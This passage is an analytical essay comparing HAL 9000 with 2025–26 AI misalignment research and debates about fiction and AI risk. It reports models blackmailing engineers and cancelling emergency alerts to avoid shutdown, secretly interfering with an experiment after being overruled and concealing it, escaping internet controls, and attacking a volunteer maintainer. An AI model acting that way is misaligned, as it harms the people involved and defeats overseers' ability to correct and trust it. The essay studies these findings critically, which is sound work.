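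In some versions, the model faced no threat, but the company adopted a different goal from the one the model had been given. This alone led some models to leak documents. Other versions combined a threat with a conflict over goals. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model, whose stated goal was to serve American interests, as reasoning that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability", which is close to what HAL tells Bowman about the mission. In the most extreme scenario, an executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and many of the models cancelled the emergency alert. The researchers acknowledged that this scenario was highly contrived.

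The models may also have detected that the situations were artificial. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to state whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the engineer in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. A model's statement about its situation may not drive its behaviour, but this result makes it hard to dismiss the blackmail as role-play in an obvious test.

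Anthropic had not seen this behaviour in real use of Claude when it published the results. There is some later evidence of milder misbehaviour. According to Fortune, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 cases, about one for every 260 transcripts, in which a system acted against the user's intentions or did something deceptive or covert, a category much wider than blackmail.

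### Newer models

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has avoided blackmail completely in the original test. Haiku 4.5's result is less reassuring than it sounds, because Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios. The same kind of training brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

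A model that gets a perfect score on a famous test can still have other problems. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new, serious failures by putting models from six developers into invented jobs. In one scenario, a model working as a research agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project's leaders had overruled it. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models.

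Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 concealed something once, and the other ten models never did. Models overruled the team openly much more often, for example by putting the experiment on hold and saying so. Claude Opus 4.6 openly overruled the team in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in seven.

These numbers are rough because each model had only 20 runs. A model that concealed nothing in those runs could still conceal something up to about 16% of the time. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario by trying it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another model's lower score may only mean that nobody found a version in which it would conceal something. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of the 20 runs, more than any other model's.

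Another scenario had the opposite problem. A fictional founder who was closing a company had paid himself $35,000 from its account. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped him mislead the investors and removed the payment from a record, though it refused to help him fake the board's approval. In another, it recognised the fraud and reported it to a lawyer and the investors without telling him. A more obedient model would not have reported him, but it would also have helped him fake the approval.

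Two incidents in 2026 affected real people or companies. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent that offered a change to widely used free software. When the volunteer in charge rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider. *Forget Skynet* (Rojas, 2026) reports that in July, during a security test, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and entered the systems of outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI attributed this partly to the models' persistence. Some gave up on tasks they apparently could not solve, while others tried increasingly risky ways to finish them.

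### Point by point

| Point of comparison | HAL | Real systems, 2025–26 | Does it bear on risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | Must inform the crew and keep a secret from them | Receive a goal that their operators later contradict | Yes |
| Deception | Reports a false fault and blames human error | Mostly open in 2025, sometimes concealed in 2026 | Yes |
| Reaction to shutdown | Kills first and pleads later | Plead if they can, but many resorted to blackmail in tests | Yes |
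| Physical equipment | Controls doors, pods and life support | Mostly use email, files and programs | Yes, because it limits the damage |
| Feeling | Says that it is afraid | Often express distress or joy | Not much |
| Number | One on the ship and a twin on Earth | Many copies at once | Yes, but HAL is a poor guide |
| Source of behaviour | Orders from mission planners, on top of learning in the novel | Learned from text and further training, plus instructions | Yes |

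Real AI systems most resemble HAL in how they handle conflicting instructions, at least if one accepts the novel's account of HAL. The real conflicts are more ordinary. A manager might tell an agent in January to keep a project on schedule no matter what, then cancel the project in June. A sensible employee would know that the second instruction replaces the first, but some models in the tests acted as if the earlier instruction still justified resisting the later one.

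The evidence on deception has become more worrying. Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 nearly always described its harmful actions openly and was bad at doing harm subtly. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that an early version deceived strategically more than any other leading model it had studied, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic attributed this largely to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, which it later reduced, but it did not repeat Apollo's tests on the final model. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro could interfere with an experiment and then report that everything had gone normally. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, it admitted this when the project leader questioned it directly, whereas HAL never makes such an admission about the antenna.

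Physical control determines how much harm a bad decision can do. HAL could shut off life support for three hibernating crew members. A model with access only to email can ruin a career, and one with access to other companies' computers can do damage that the people running it may not notice at first. But a model lacks control of a pod or an airlock because of where people have installed it, and they can give it that control without changing the model.

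HAL's fear is a poor guide to risk, because a system can say it is afraid whether or not it feels anything. The expression itself may still matter to engineers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes expresses panic while playing the video game *Pokémon* and appears to make worse decisions when it does. HAL's calm voice and polite refusals, which attract headline writers to the comparison, have no such practical importance.

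The film barely addresses copies, although HAL's twin on Earth catches HAL's mistake. Copies of one language model share their training, so they may well share a mistake too. A company could use a different model as a check, but the study that Toback describes casts some doubt on that solution. Researchers at two University of California campuses tested seven models from several developers and found that models defied instructions in order to protect another AI from deactivation.

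The source of the behaviour affects how people can find a fault. HAL's planners could have discovered the contradiction by reading their own orders. Developers can read a system prompt, but they cannot read a model's tendencies the same way, because those come from training on huge amounts of text. While investigating why early versions of Claude Opus 4 complied with dangerous requests, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out a set of training examples about harmful instructions. The omission was only part of the cause, and Anthropic needed several other changes to fix the problem.

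### HAL or Skynet

Rojas argues that HAL is a better warning than Skynet because HAL can be dangerous without hating anyone. It has two orders it cannot reconcile, and the astronauts get in the way. Rojas compares this with asking a machine to get you to the airport as quickly as possible. A human driver doesn't need to be told not to steal a car or cut through a playground. Nobody can list every exception, and a missing one becomes more dangerous as the machine gains freedom to act. BGR makes a similar distinction and adds that nobody ordered HAL to put the mission ahead of human life.

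HAL is a good choice for explaining misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its makers or users intended, because the story directs attention to instructions, authority and the off switch, all of which people can do something about. Clarke's version of HAL works best for this purpose. Kubrick explained HAL's behavior in emotional terms, and someone who has only seen the film could reasonably conclude that the trouble began when the computer developed feelings.

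HAL also fits some recent cases less well than Rojas suggests. He presents OpenAI's July incident as a real example of the same basic problem, but his account includes no contradictory orders like HAL's. The models kept trying to complete a task they had been given, which is closer to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose broom keeps fetching water.

Others think that HAL and Skynet are both misleading. *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, a sceptical analysis of the 2025 tests, says that the model's outputs reflect incentives people accidentally built into its training, and that the model is neither evil nor selfish. TechRadar similarly warns against imagining that a model reads *2001*, understands HAL and decides to become like it. On this view, both films teach people to look for the moment when a machine becomes conscious. A hospital manager who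 buys a scheduling agent might then ask whether it is conscious, when it would be more useful to ask which records it can change without approval.

Psychological language can still be useful even though, as the sceptics rightly say, none of the tests depends on consciousness. Marks and colleagues distinguish between the language model, which predicts text, and "the Assistant", the character whose part it writes in a conversation. Readers can predict what Hamlet will do from his beliefs and wishes, although he doesn't exist. Marks and colleagues argue that people can often predict the Assistant's behaviour in the same way, from its apparent character, whether or not anything feels what the character expresses. HAL could be a decent guide to such a character even if he is a bad guide to the machinery that produces it.

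### Did the models learn the part from stories?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. During this stage, called pretraining, it learns to imitate all sorts of people, real and invented. Developers then turn it into a helpful assistant in post-training, which Marks and colleagues think mostly refines a character that the model could already write. The model learns early in this process that the character is an AI, and many of the AIs in its training text are villains. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of the argument, names HAL 9000 and the Terminator as "concerning baggage". Amodei had made a related point in January 2026, writing that stories of rebellious AI might shape a model's expectations about its own behaviour and so lead it to rebel.

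In May 2026 Anthropic said it believed the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (Euronews, 2026). That phrase would cover news reports, online arguments and research papers about dangerous AI as well as science fiction, though many readers took it to mean science fiction.

Models can pick up details from such text. Claude Opus 4's pretraining data included about 150,000 transcripts from a published experiment in which researchers told a model that it worked for Jones Foods, an invented chicken company, and watched whether it deceived them. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes behaved as if Jones Foods were real and had helped to train it. Anthropic largely removed this behaviour and thinks it very unlikely that the transcripts affected the model more widely. In another case, researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words implying that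 it had a secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded an interest in paperclips.

It is harder to show that stories caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treats the test as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and continues it the way such stories usually go. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test when the scenario gave the AI a random name instead of Claude. This fits their explanation, because the safety training was about a character called Claude.

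Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change the character by training models on other texts. Documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In a further experiment, adding about 12,000 stories in which AIs calmly handled criticism and difficult conversations reduced blackmail and similar behaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3, compared with training on the other material alone. They don't know whether the calmness matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would have the same effect.

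But a remedy can work without revealing the cause. The same researchers got the rate on a group of similar tests down from 22% to about 1% with conversations in which Claude advises a person on an ethical dilemma and no heroic AIs appear. They also put much of the blame on Anthropic's own safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat and had not covered agents that use tools. That gap allowed the bad behaviour to appear, even if it originally came from stories.

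The blackmail doesn't look much like HAL's behavior either, since HAL never threatens to expose anyone's secrets. Cornered characters who discover an affair and use it as leverage appear in thrillers about people, and the model was presumably trained on plenty of those as well.

The most direct experiment is in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), where Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained small language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed, including passages about villains such as HAL. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. These documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film summaries.

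Each model then answered two sets of questions, thousands in total. Each question described a short scenario and offered two actions, one acceptable and one bad, which might, for example, help an AI avoid shutdown. The invented documents covered the situations in the first set but not those in the second. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training.

| Text about AI | First set of questions | Second set of questions |
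|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect. They lowered the rate by 36 points on the first set and 34 on the second, whereas bad examples raised it by six points on the first and not at all on the second. Even the 51% is about what a model would score by choosing at random. Removing text about AI helped considerably, but the researchers removed nearly all of it, factual as well as fictional, so the result doesn't show that the absence of HAL made the difference. The shortage of examples of an AI facing a hard choice and behaving well seems to have done more harm than text about villains.

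Post-training reduced the differences between the models but did not remove them. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model pretrained with bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train a model out of behaviour it has already learned to recognise. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the harm persisted after post-training.

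These models were far smaller than the leading ones, and they answered multiple-choice questions instead of carrying out tasks. The researchers also had the budget for only one training run of each version. Neither group trained a large model on data without hostile AI stories and then gave it the blackmail test, which would be the obvious way to check Anthropic's explanation.

### Why imitation can still be dangerous

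The Next Web (2026) gives what it calls the simplest possible explanation of the blackmail, which is that the test resembled a familiar story and the model produced the usual next step. This explanation doesn't require the model to have goals of its own, and some readers may conclude from it that there was nothing to worry about.

That conclusion confuses the cause of an action with its effects. A teenager who robs a shop because he saw it done in a film has still robbed the shop. If a model sends an engineer a threatening email because it is imitating a story, the engineer still receives the threat. Learning that an agent had copied its tone from someone else's blog would not have helped the volunteer it attacked online in 2026.

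The tests were invented, but this offers little reassurance because real companies replace their software and their employees write indiscreet emails. If the model responds to that pattern in a test, it may also respond to it in a real inbox. This is more plausible because Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail more often when it said it believed the scenario was real.

The explanation matters for prevention. If models copy characters, developers should expect the worst behaviour in situations that resemble a plot, and they can give the models better characters to copy. If a model has learned to pursue a goal and treats replacement as an obstacle, new stories might change how it talks about the goal without making it pursue the goal any less. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour comes from the character. The model could be a neutral simulator, in which only the character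 has goals, or it could have goals of its own and use the character as a mask. They also warn that longer post-training, which companies are already using, could make future models less like the characters in their training data.

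## Whether fiction is evidence for or against a risk

Some people cite HAL as a reason to expect trouble from real machines, and others dismiss warnings about AI because they sound like *2001*. Each argument is usually a single remark, such as "haven't you seen *2001*?" or "that's just science fiction", so it helps to write out the steps.

### From HAL to a real danger

An argument from the film to real computers needs something like this:

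1. HAL was a capable computer that received conflicting orders and killed most of its crew.
2. Real AI systems are becoming as capable as HAL, and they sometimes receive conflicting orders too.
3. Computers that are alike in these ways will probably behave alike.
4. Real AI systems will therefore probably kill people in their care.

Kubrick and Clarke made up what HAL did. If HAL had been real, this would be a reasonable argument from a single case, like investigators reasoning from one crashed aircraft to others of the same model. But the writers could change HAL's behavior without learning anything new about computers. In their earliest draft, the computer refuses to kill hibernating people, and in the film it kills three of them.

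Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, uses the term "fictional evidence" for invented events that people treat as observations. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he argues that most people treat a film more like history from somewhere far away than like a forecast. People who had seen the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the story, but they object to plans for clever machines by asking whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. Yudkowsky admits to making the same mistake. When somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel to show that connecting a brain to a computer would not make people much cleverer, he replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then realised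 that Vinge had invented the character.

A story also has to be specific. A novelist has to choose one outcome and fill in the details, while a forecaster can give a range or admit to not knowing. In *2001*, for example, one computer runs the whole ship, its makers think it cannot err, they give it a secret to keep, it fears disconnection, and it kills to prevent that. If these five details were independent and each had an even chance of coming true, which is generous, the chance of all five would be 1 in 32, or about 3%.

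Yudkowsky makes the same point with bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds in favour of an idea. He suggests that a future as detailed as the one in *The Matrix* might need 100 bits, so the odds against it start at about 10³⁰ to 1. After 98 bits, the odds would still be four to one against, but another five would make them eight to one in favour. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to find a possibility worth asking about, and someone who begins by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped that step. The figure of 100 bits is an illustration, since nobody has measured how improbable such a future is.

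People who mention HAL only as a word association aren't using fiction as evidence, because they aren't drawing a conclusion from it.

### From science fiction to no danger

The dismissal also has a missing step, which is easier to see in full:

1. The idea that AI could turn against people comes from science fiction.
2. Science fiction writers invent their stories.
3. An idea that comes from an invented story is false, or too unlikely to matter.
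4. AI therefore will not turn against people.

The origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true, and philosophers call the assumption that it does the genetic fallacy. H. G. Wells wrote about a Martian invasion in 1898 and about atomic bombs in 1914. Physicists built atomic bombs some thirty years later, but Martians have never invaded. The fact that both ideas appeared in Wells's novels would not have helped a reader in 1920 decide which one to worry about.

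Bostrom (2002) makes a more careful case that stories distort people's sense of risk. In *Existential Risks*, an early philosophical survey of ways humanity could end, he reasons that if films and novels shape which futures seem realistic, people would overestimate dangers that make a good story and underestimate dull ones. He calls this "good-story bias". His example is a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, without warning and with nobody to replace it. He thinks this may be much more probable than human heroes defeating an army of robots, but few people make films about sudden extinction because they wouldn't be much fun to watch.

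A sceptic could rightly use this to lower their estimate of the chance of a robot uprising. But the same correction raises the estimated chance of dangers that people don't make films about. Bostrom thought it might increase the estimate of total risk. The table uses invented figures for somebody who starts with a 5% estimate of the chance of disaster from AI.

| Kind of disaster | First estimate | After allowing for good-story bias |
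|---|---|---|
| A war between people and robots | 4% | 1% |
| A machine pursues a badly chosen goal, and no war follows | 1% | 5% |
| Total | 5% | 6% |

The total could have fallen with other figures. Good-story bias is a reason to shift probability from one disaster to another, but it does not determine how much to shift.

It can also be hard to tell which disasters are the dull ones. In Bostrom's own example, somebody asks a badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far cleverer than people) to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The scenario has no war or hero, but its plot is that of the sorcerer's apprentice on a larger scale, and people have enjoyed that story for more than two centuries.

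Bostrom was also careful to introduce good-story bias with the word "suppose". Fiction seems to affect what people picture much more than what they expect, so the public's bias may be fairly small.

### What a story can reveal

Someone who cites HAL as a warning can treat the film as a thought experiment, an imagined case used to work out what follows from a set of assumptions, without claiming that it is evidence of how computers behave. HAL's orders to tell the truth, keep a secret and complete the mission are each reasonable, but HAL may be able to obey all three only if there is no crew aboard. This refutes the idea that orders that are harmless individually must be harmless together, because one possible counterexample, even an invented one, is enough to refute a claim about every case.

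The repaired argument has a more modest conclusion:

1. A set of reasonable orders can leave harm as the only way to obey them all.
2. People who give orders to real AI systems do not check every combination.
3. A capable system might find the harmful way and take it.
4. Developers should therefore look for such combinations and test what their systems do.

*2001* supports only the claim that such sets of orders exist, which an engineer could have worked out without the film. Tests in which models blackmailed invented engineers are far more relevant than HAL to whether a real system would take the harmful way. The thought experiment also gives no probability. It assumes that HAL follows its orders to the letter and that none of them is to keep the crew alive, and a designer could reject either assumption.

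Fiction is a poor thought experiment when the author decides the point in dispute. Asimov's reliable robot laws and *WarGames* both have this weakness. The film's game of noughts and crosses makes a satisfying ending, but it is not a good reason to trust a real missile system. A reasonable check is whether the reasoning still works without the characters and the plot.

### Warnings before the technology worked

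The argument that AI risk is just science fiction can also be repaired. If someone fears robots with glowing red eyes and can give no reason except *The Terminator*, he would fear them whether or not they were likely, so his fear is not evidence of how likely they are. This version of the argument gives a reason to distrust beliefs that come from fiction and have no other support.

That principle seems right to me, but it justifies dismissing the worry about AI only if nothing else supports that worry.

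 History offers a test, because three well-known scientists published warnings before *2001* came out, when no computer could hold a conversation.

Alan Turing discussed the possibility of machines overtaking people in two talks on BBC radio in 1951, which *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes at length. In the talk of 15 May, he said that a machine able to think might think better than people do. He said people would feel humbled as a species even if they kept such machines under control by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He compared this with the chance that pigs or rats might overtake humanity, which troubles nobody because it would take millions of years. He thought that if machines overtook humanity at all, they would almost certainly do so within a thousand years.

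The danger in that talk is mostly to human pride. In the other talk, Turing said that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so they would soon surpass people. He concluded that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. He gave reasons why machines might become cleverer than people, but his only support for the claim that cleverer machines would take control was Butler's novel. Butler's professor does describe a way it could happen, through people's growing dependence on machines, and anyone can look for signs of that in real life.

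Gonçalves interprets the talks as satire with a serious purpose. Turing was teasing intellectuals who feared for their own position, and he hoped that machines would help distribute power more widely, but he did think such machines were possible. If so, he was less alarmed than the quotations suggest in isolation.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, explained in more detail how a machine could escape its maker's control. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that a machine can do only what its maker put into it and so must stay under its maker's control. His counterexample was a real draughts program that adjusted its strategy based on past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed it.

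Wiener argued that a machine is dangerous when it works too fast for people to understand what it is doing and step in, and the purpose they gave it differs from what they want. Either condition can be harmless alone, because people have time to correct a slow machine and don't need to correct one with the right purpose. He therefore wrote that people had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

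He gave two examples that involve no magic. In the first, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt. By the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the factory has filled the warehouse with bottles that nobody will buy. In the second, a military computer learns strategy from war games, since nobody can give it experience of many real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the computer may choose a strategy that wins on points but destroys the country.

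Wiener also drew freely on stories. He cited Butler, the sorcerer's apprentice, and W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. He also cited the fisherman in the *Arabian Nights* who frees a genie. Wiener offered these tales as examples of magic that takes people literally, but the genie fits badly because he acts from malice, having vowed to kill the man who frees him. The mistake doesn't weaken Wiener's argument, because the draughts program and the bottle factory are enough to support it.

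I. J. Good, who later advised Kubrick, thought about what would happen once machines could design machines. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, expected an "explosion" of improvement that might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving people. His better-known paper of 1965, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, sets out the reasoning:

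1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Such a machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers treats this as the basic argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument doesn't rely on fiction, but it leaves open how large each improvement would be. If the first redesign adds 10 points of ability, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, the total gain never reaches 20, and there would be no explosion. Good did not argue that the machine would be hostile. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought human survival depended on building one soon.

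Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. He also discussed a story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it doesn't want to lose its job. In the public lecture *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, the AI researcher Wilks (2019) puts Turing's and Good's warnings next to HAL, as earlier and more sober versions of the same idea.

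The history therefore counts against dismissing the danger as mere fiction. By 1965 there were arguments for taking it seriously that did not depend on a story, except for Turing's step from cleverness to control. But nobody can show that these men would have thought of the danger without novels, since Turing and Wiener both knew Butler's work. Burck believed in 1964 that the fear came first, and that the computer had made real what people already felt about the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster. He may have been right about the public, but that would not affect Wiener's argument about the bottle factory.

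The suspicion is still a good reason to doubt particular details. An army of human-shaped robots, a hatred of people, and a sudden awakening all come from films, and anyone who expects them should have to give another reason. The Singularity Institute, a research group Yudkowsky helped found, likewise described a "robot rebellion" by resentful machines as science fiction. It expected the danger to come from machines that were indifferent to people and competed with them for resources.

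### What LeCun and Russell disagree about

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is probably the best-known sceptic. In a 2019 article, "Don't Fear the Terminator", he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Humans have that wish, they argued, because they evolved as social animals that competed for rank and survival. A machine has no such history and will have only the goals its designers build into it. LeCun and Zador were more concerned about people using AI as a weapon and about lost jobs.

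Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, agrees that a machine needs no hatred or love of power, but he thinks it can be dangerous without them. In an online exchange about the article, he described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Somebody might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that would disable that person.

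Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 1% chance of somebody switching the robot off and that fetching the coffee is worth one point. The robot's expected score is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. A robot that only maximises its expected score will press the button because it can't fetch coffee when it is off, even though it has no instinct to survive. Russell's point was that the same holds for any chance above zero.

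LeCun replied that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine such an open-ended goal without safeguards. In the example, any penalty above 0.01 points for harming the person is enough. This is a good answer to the coffee robot example, but Russell worries that designers would have to think of every penalty in advance. A robot that loses points for hurting people might still lock the door so that nobody can reach its switch. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would have a reason to let somebody switch it off, because the attempt would be evidence that it was probably doing something wrong.

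LeCun has also argued that language models lack an understanding of the physical world and cannot really plan, which would mean dangerous machines are a long way off. This argument has become harder to defend now that AI systems work for long stretches on software and mathematics, though they are still less capable with physical objects.

Neither LeCun's case nor Russell's depends on fiction. LeCun's point about evolution is a good reason to doubt stories like Skynet's, but it doesn't apply to the sorcerer's apprentice, because the broom never wanted power. Russell likes to cite King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat, but he can make the same point with arithmetic, using the coffee robot. The two men disagree about engineering, specifically whether designers will notice and correct a badly chosen goal before the machine is powerful enough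 for it to matter.

Russell has objected to dismissing AI risk as science fiction since at least 2014. When the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, he and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, wrote in The Independent that it would be a mistake to dismiss highly intelligent machines on those grounds. The article was also very hopeful about AI, and the Royal Society quotes the passage in which they suggest that it might help to end war, disease and poverty.

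### Whether rebellion stories crowd out present harms

A story can affect what people talk about even if it proves nothing. The Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge ran a project on AI narratives that brought together more than 150 experts, and its 2018 report lists many ways such stories could do harm. False fears could draw attention away from biased decisions, privacy and unreliable digital infrastructure, which are harder to turn into a gripping story. A debate about work might concentrate on robots that replace people one for one and miss new kinds of business. Governments might regulate the wrong thing, funders might back the wrong research, and the public might refuse something useful.

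The Royal Society was reporting workshop discussions, so these are informed opinions rather than measurements. Its press release, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), presents more varied stories as a way to secure public confidence in AI, which is a different aim from helping people judge the risk correctly. The complaint also assumes that the fears are false. The report described much of what the stories depict as decades or even centuries away, but ChatGPT came out four years later, and that timetable now looks too slow for at least some of it.

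At a workshop described in the same report, however, people who had taken part in debates about nuclear power said that public fear had been partly helpful because it pushed researchers and the industry to make safety part of their work. But real disasters sustained the fear of nuclear power, so it is an imperfect precedent for a fear that began with films.

Yudkowsky, who is far more worried about AI than most of those experts were, had made a similar complaint in 2007. Journalists asked him whether the future would be like *2001* or like Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.* He thought even asking this was harmful, because it makes people wonder who would win and leaves out how many kinds of machine mind are possible and how much depends on how people build the first ones.

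Critics have since extended the complaint from films to serious warnings. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public should assess such risks, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, one scholar remarks that books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom contain wonderful stories, which make the dangers they describe easy to discuss but don't make those dangers the greatest ones. The criticism is fair in the case of Bostrom, who named good-story bias.

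If talk of extinction distracts people, those who have just read about it should care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Each group read five headlines with their opening lines, about either AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

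Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how serious they would be. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the average rating. The last column is adjusted for the number of tests the researchers ran.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
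| AI can cause catastrophe | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI can cause catastrophe | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI can cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI can cause immediate harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Immediate harms are likely | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Immediate harms are likely | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Immediate harms would be serious | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just short |
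| Immediate harms would be serious | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, and in most rows they left worry about immediate harms unchanged or slightly higher. Only the fall of 0.42 in May looks like a sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. Every group in June also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. That agrees with the 2026 polls, in which people worried more about jobs and misuse than about machines acting on their own.

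This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and use it up on extinction. It is weaker evidence about films, because participants read news headlines and answered straight away. People who had watched films about hostile machines for thirty years could have been in any of the groups, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of that exposure. The participants came from Prolific, whose users differ from the general public in their attitudes to AI. Random assignment keeps the comparison between groups fair, but the effects might be larger or smaller among other people.

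Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could raise one score without lowering another. But much of the complaint is about parliaments and newspapers, which have limited time and space. One test would be to count the hearings a legislature held on biased software before and after extinction became a common topic. Hoes rightly qualified the finding when the University of Zurich announced the results, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

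She was less careful on social media, where she called the catastrophic risks in the study "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that welcomes the findings, objects strongly to the phrase. The objection is reasonable, since the headlines were about researchers' warnings, not films.

Talk of extinction may also fail to move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that it has not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot relate the story to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. They work for organisations that want the public to demand regulation, and they wrote before the warnings of September 2026 became front-page news. But if they are right,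 campaigners who worry about extinction also have reason to talk about present harms.
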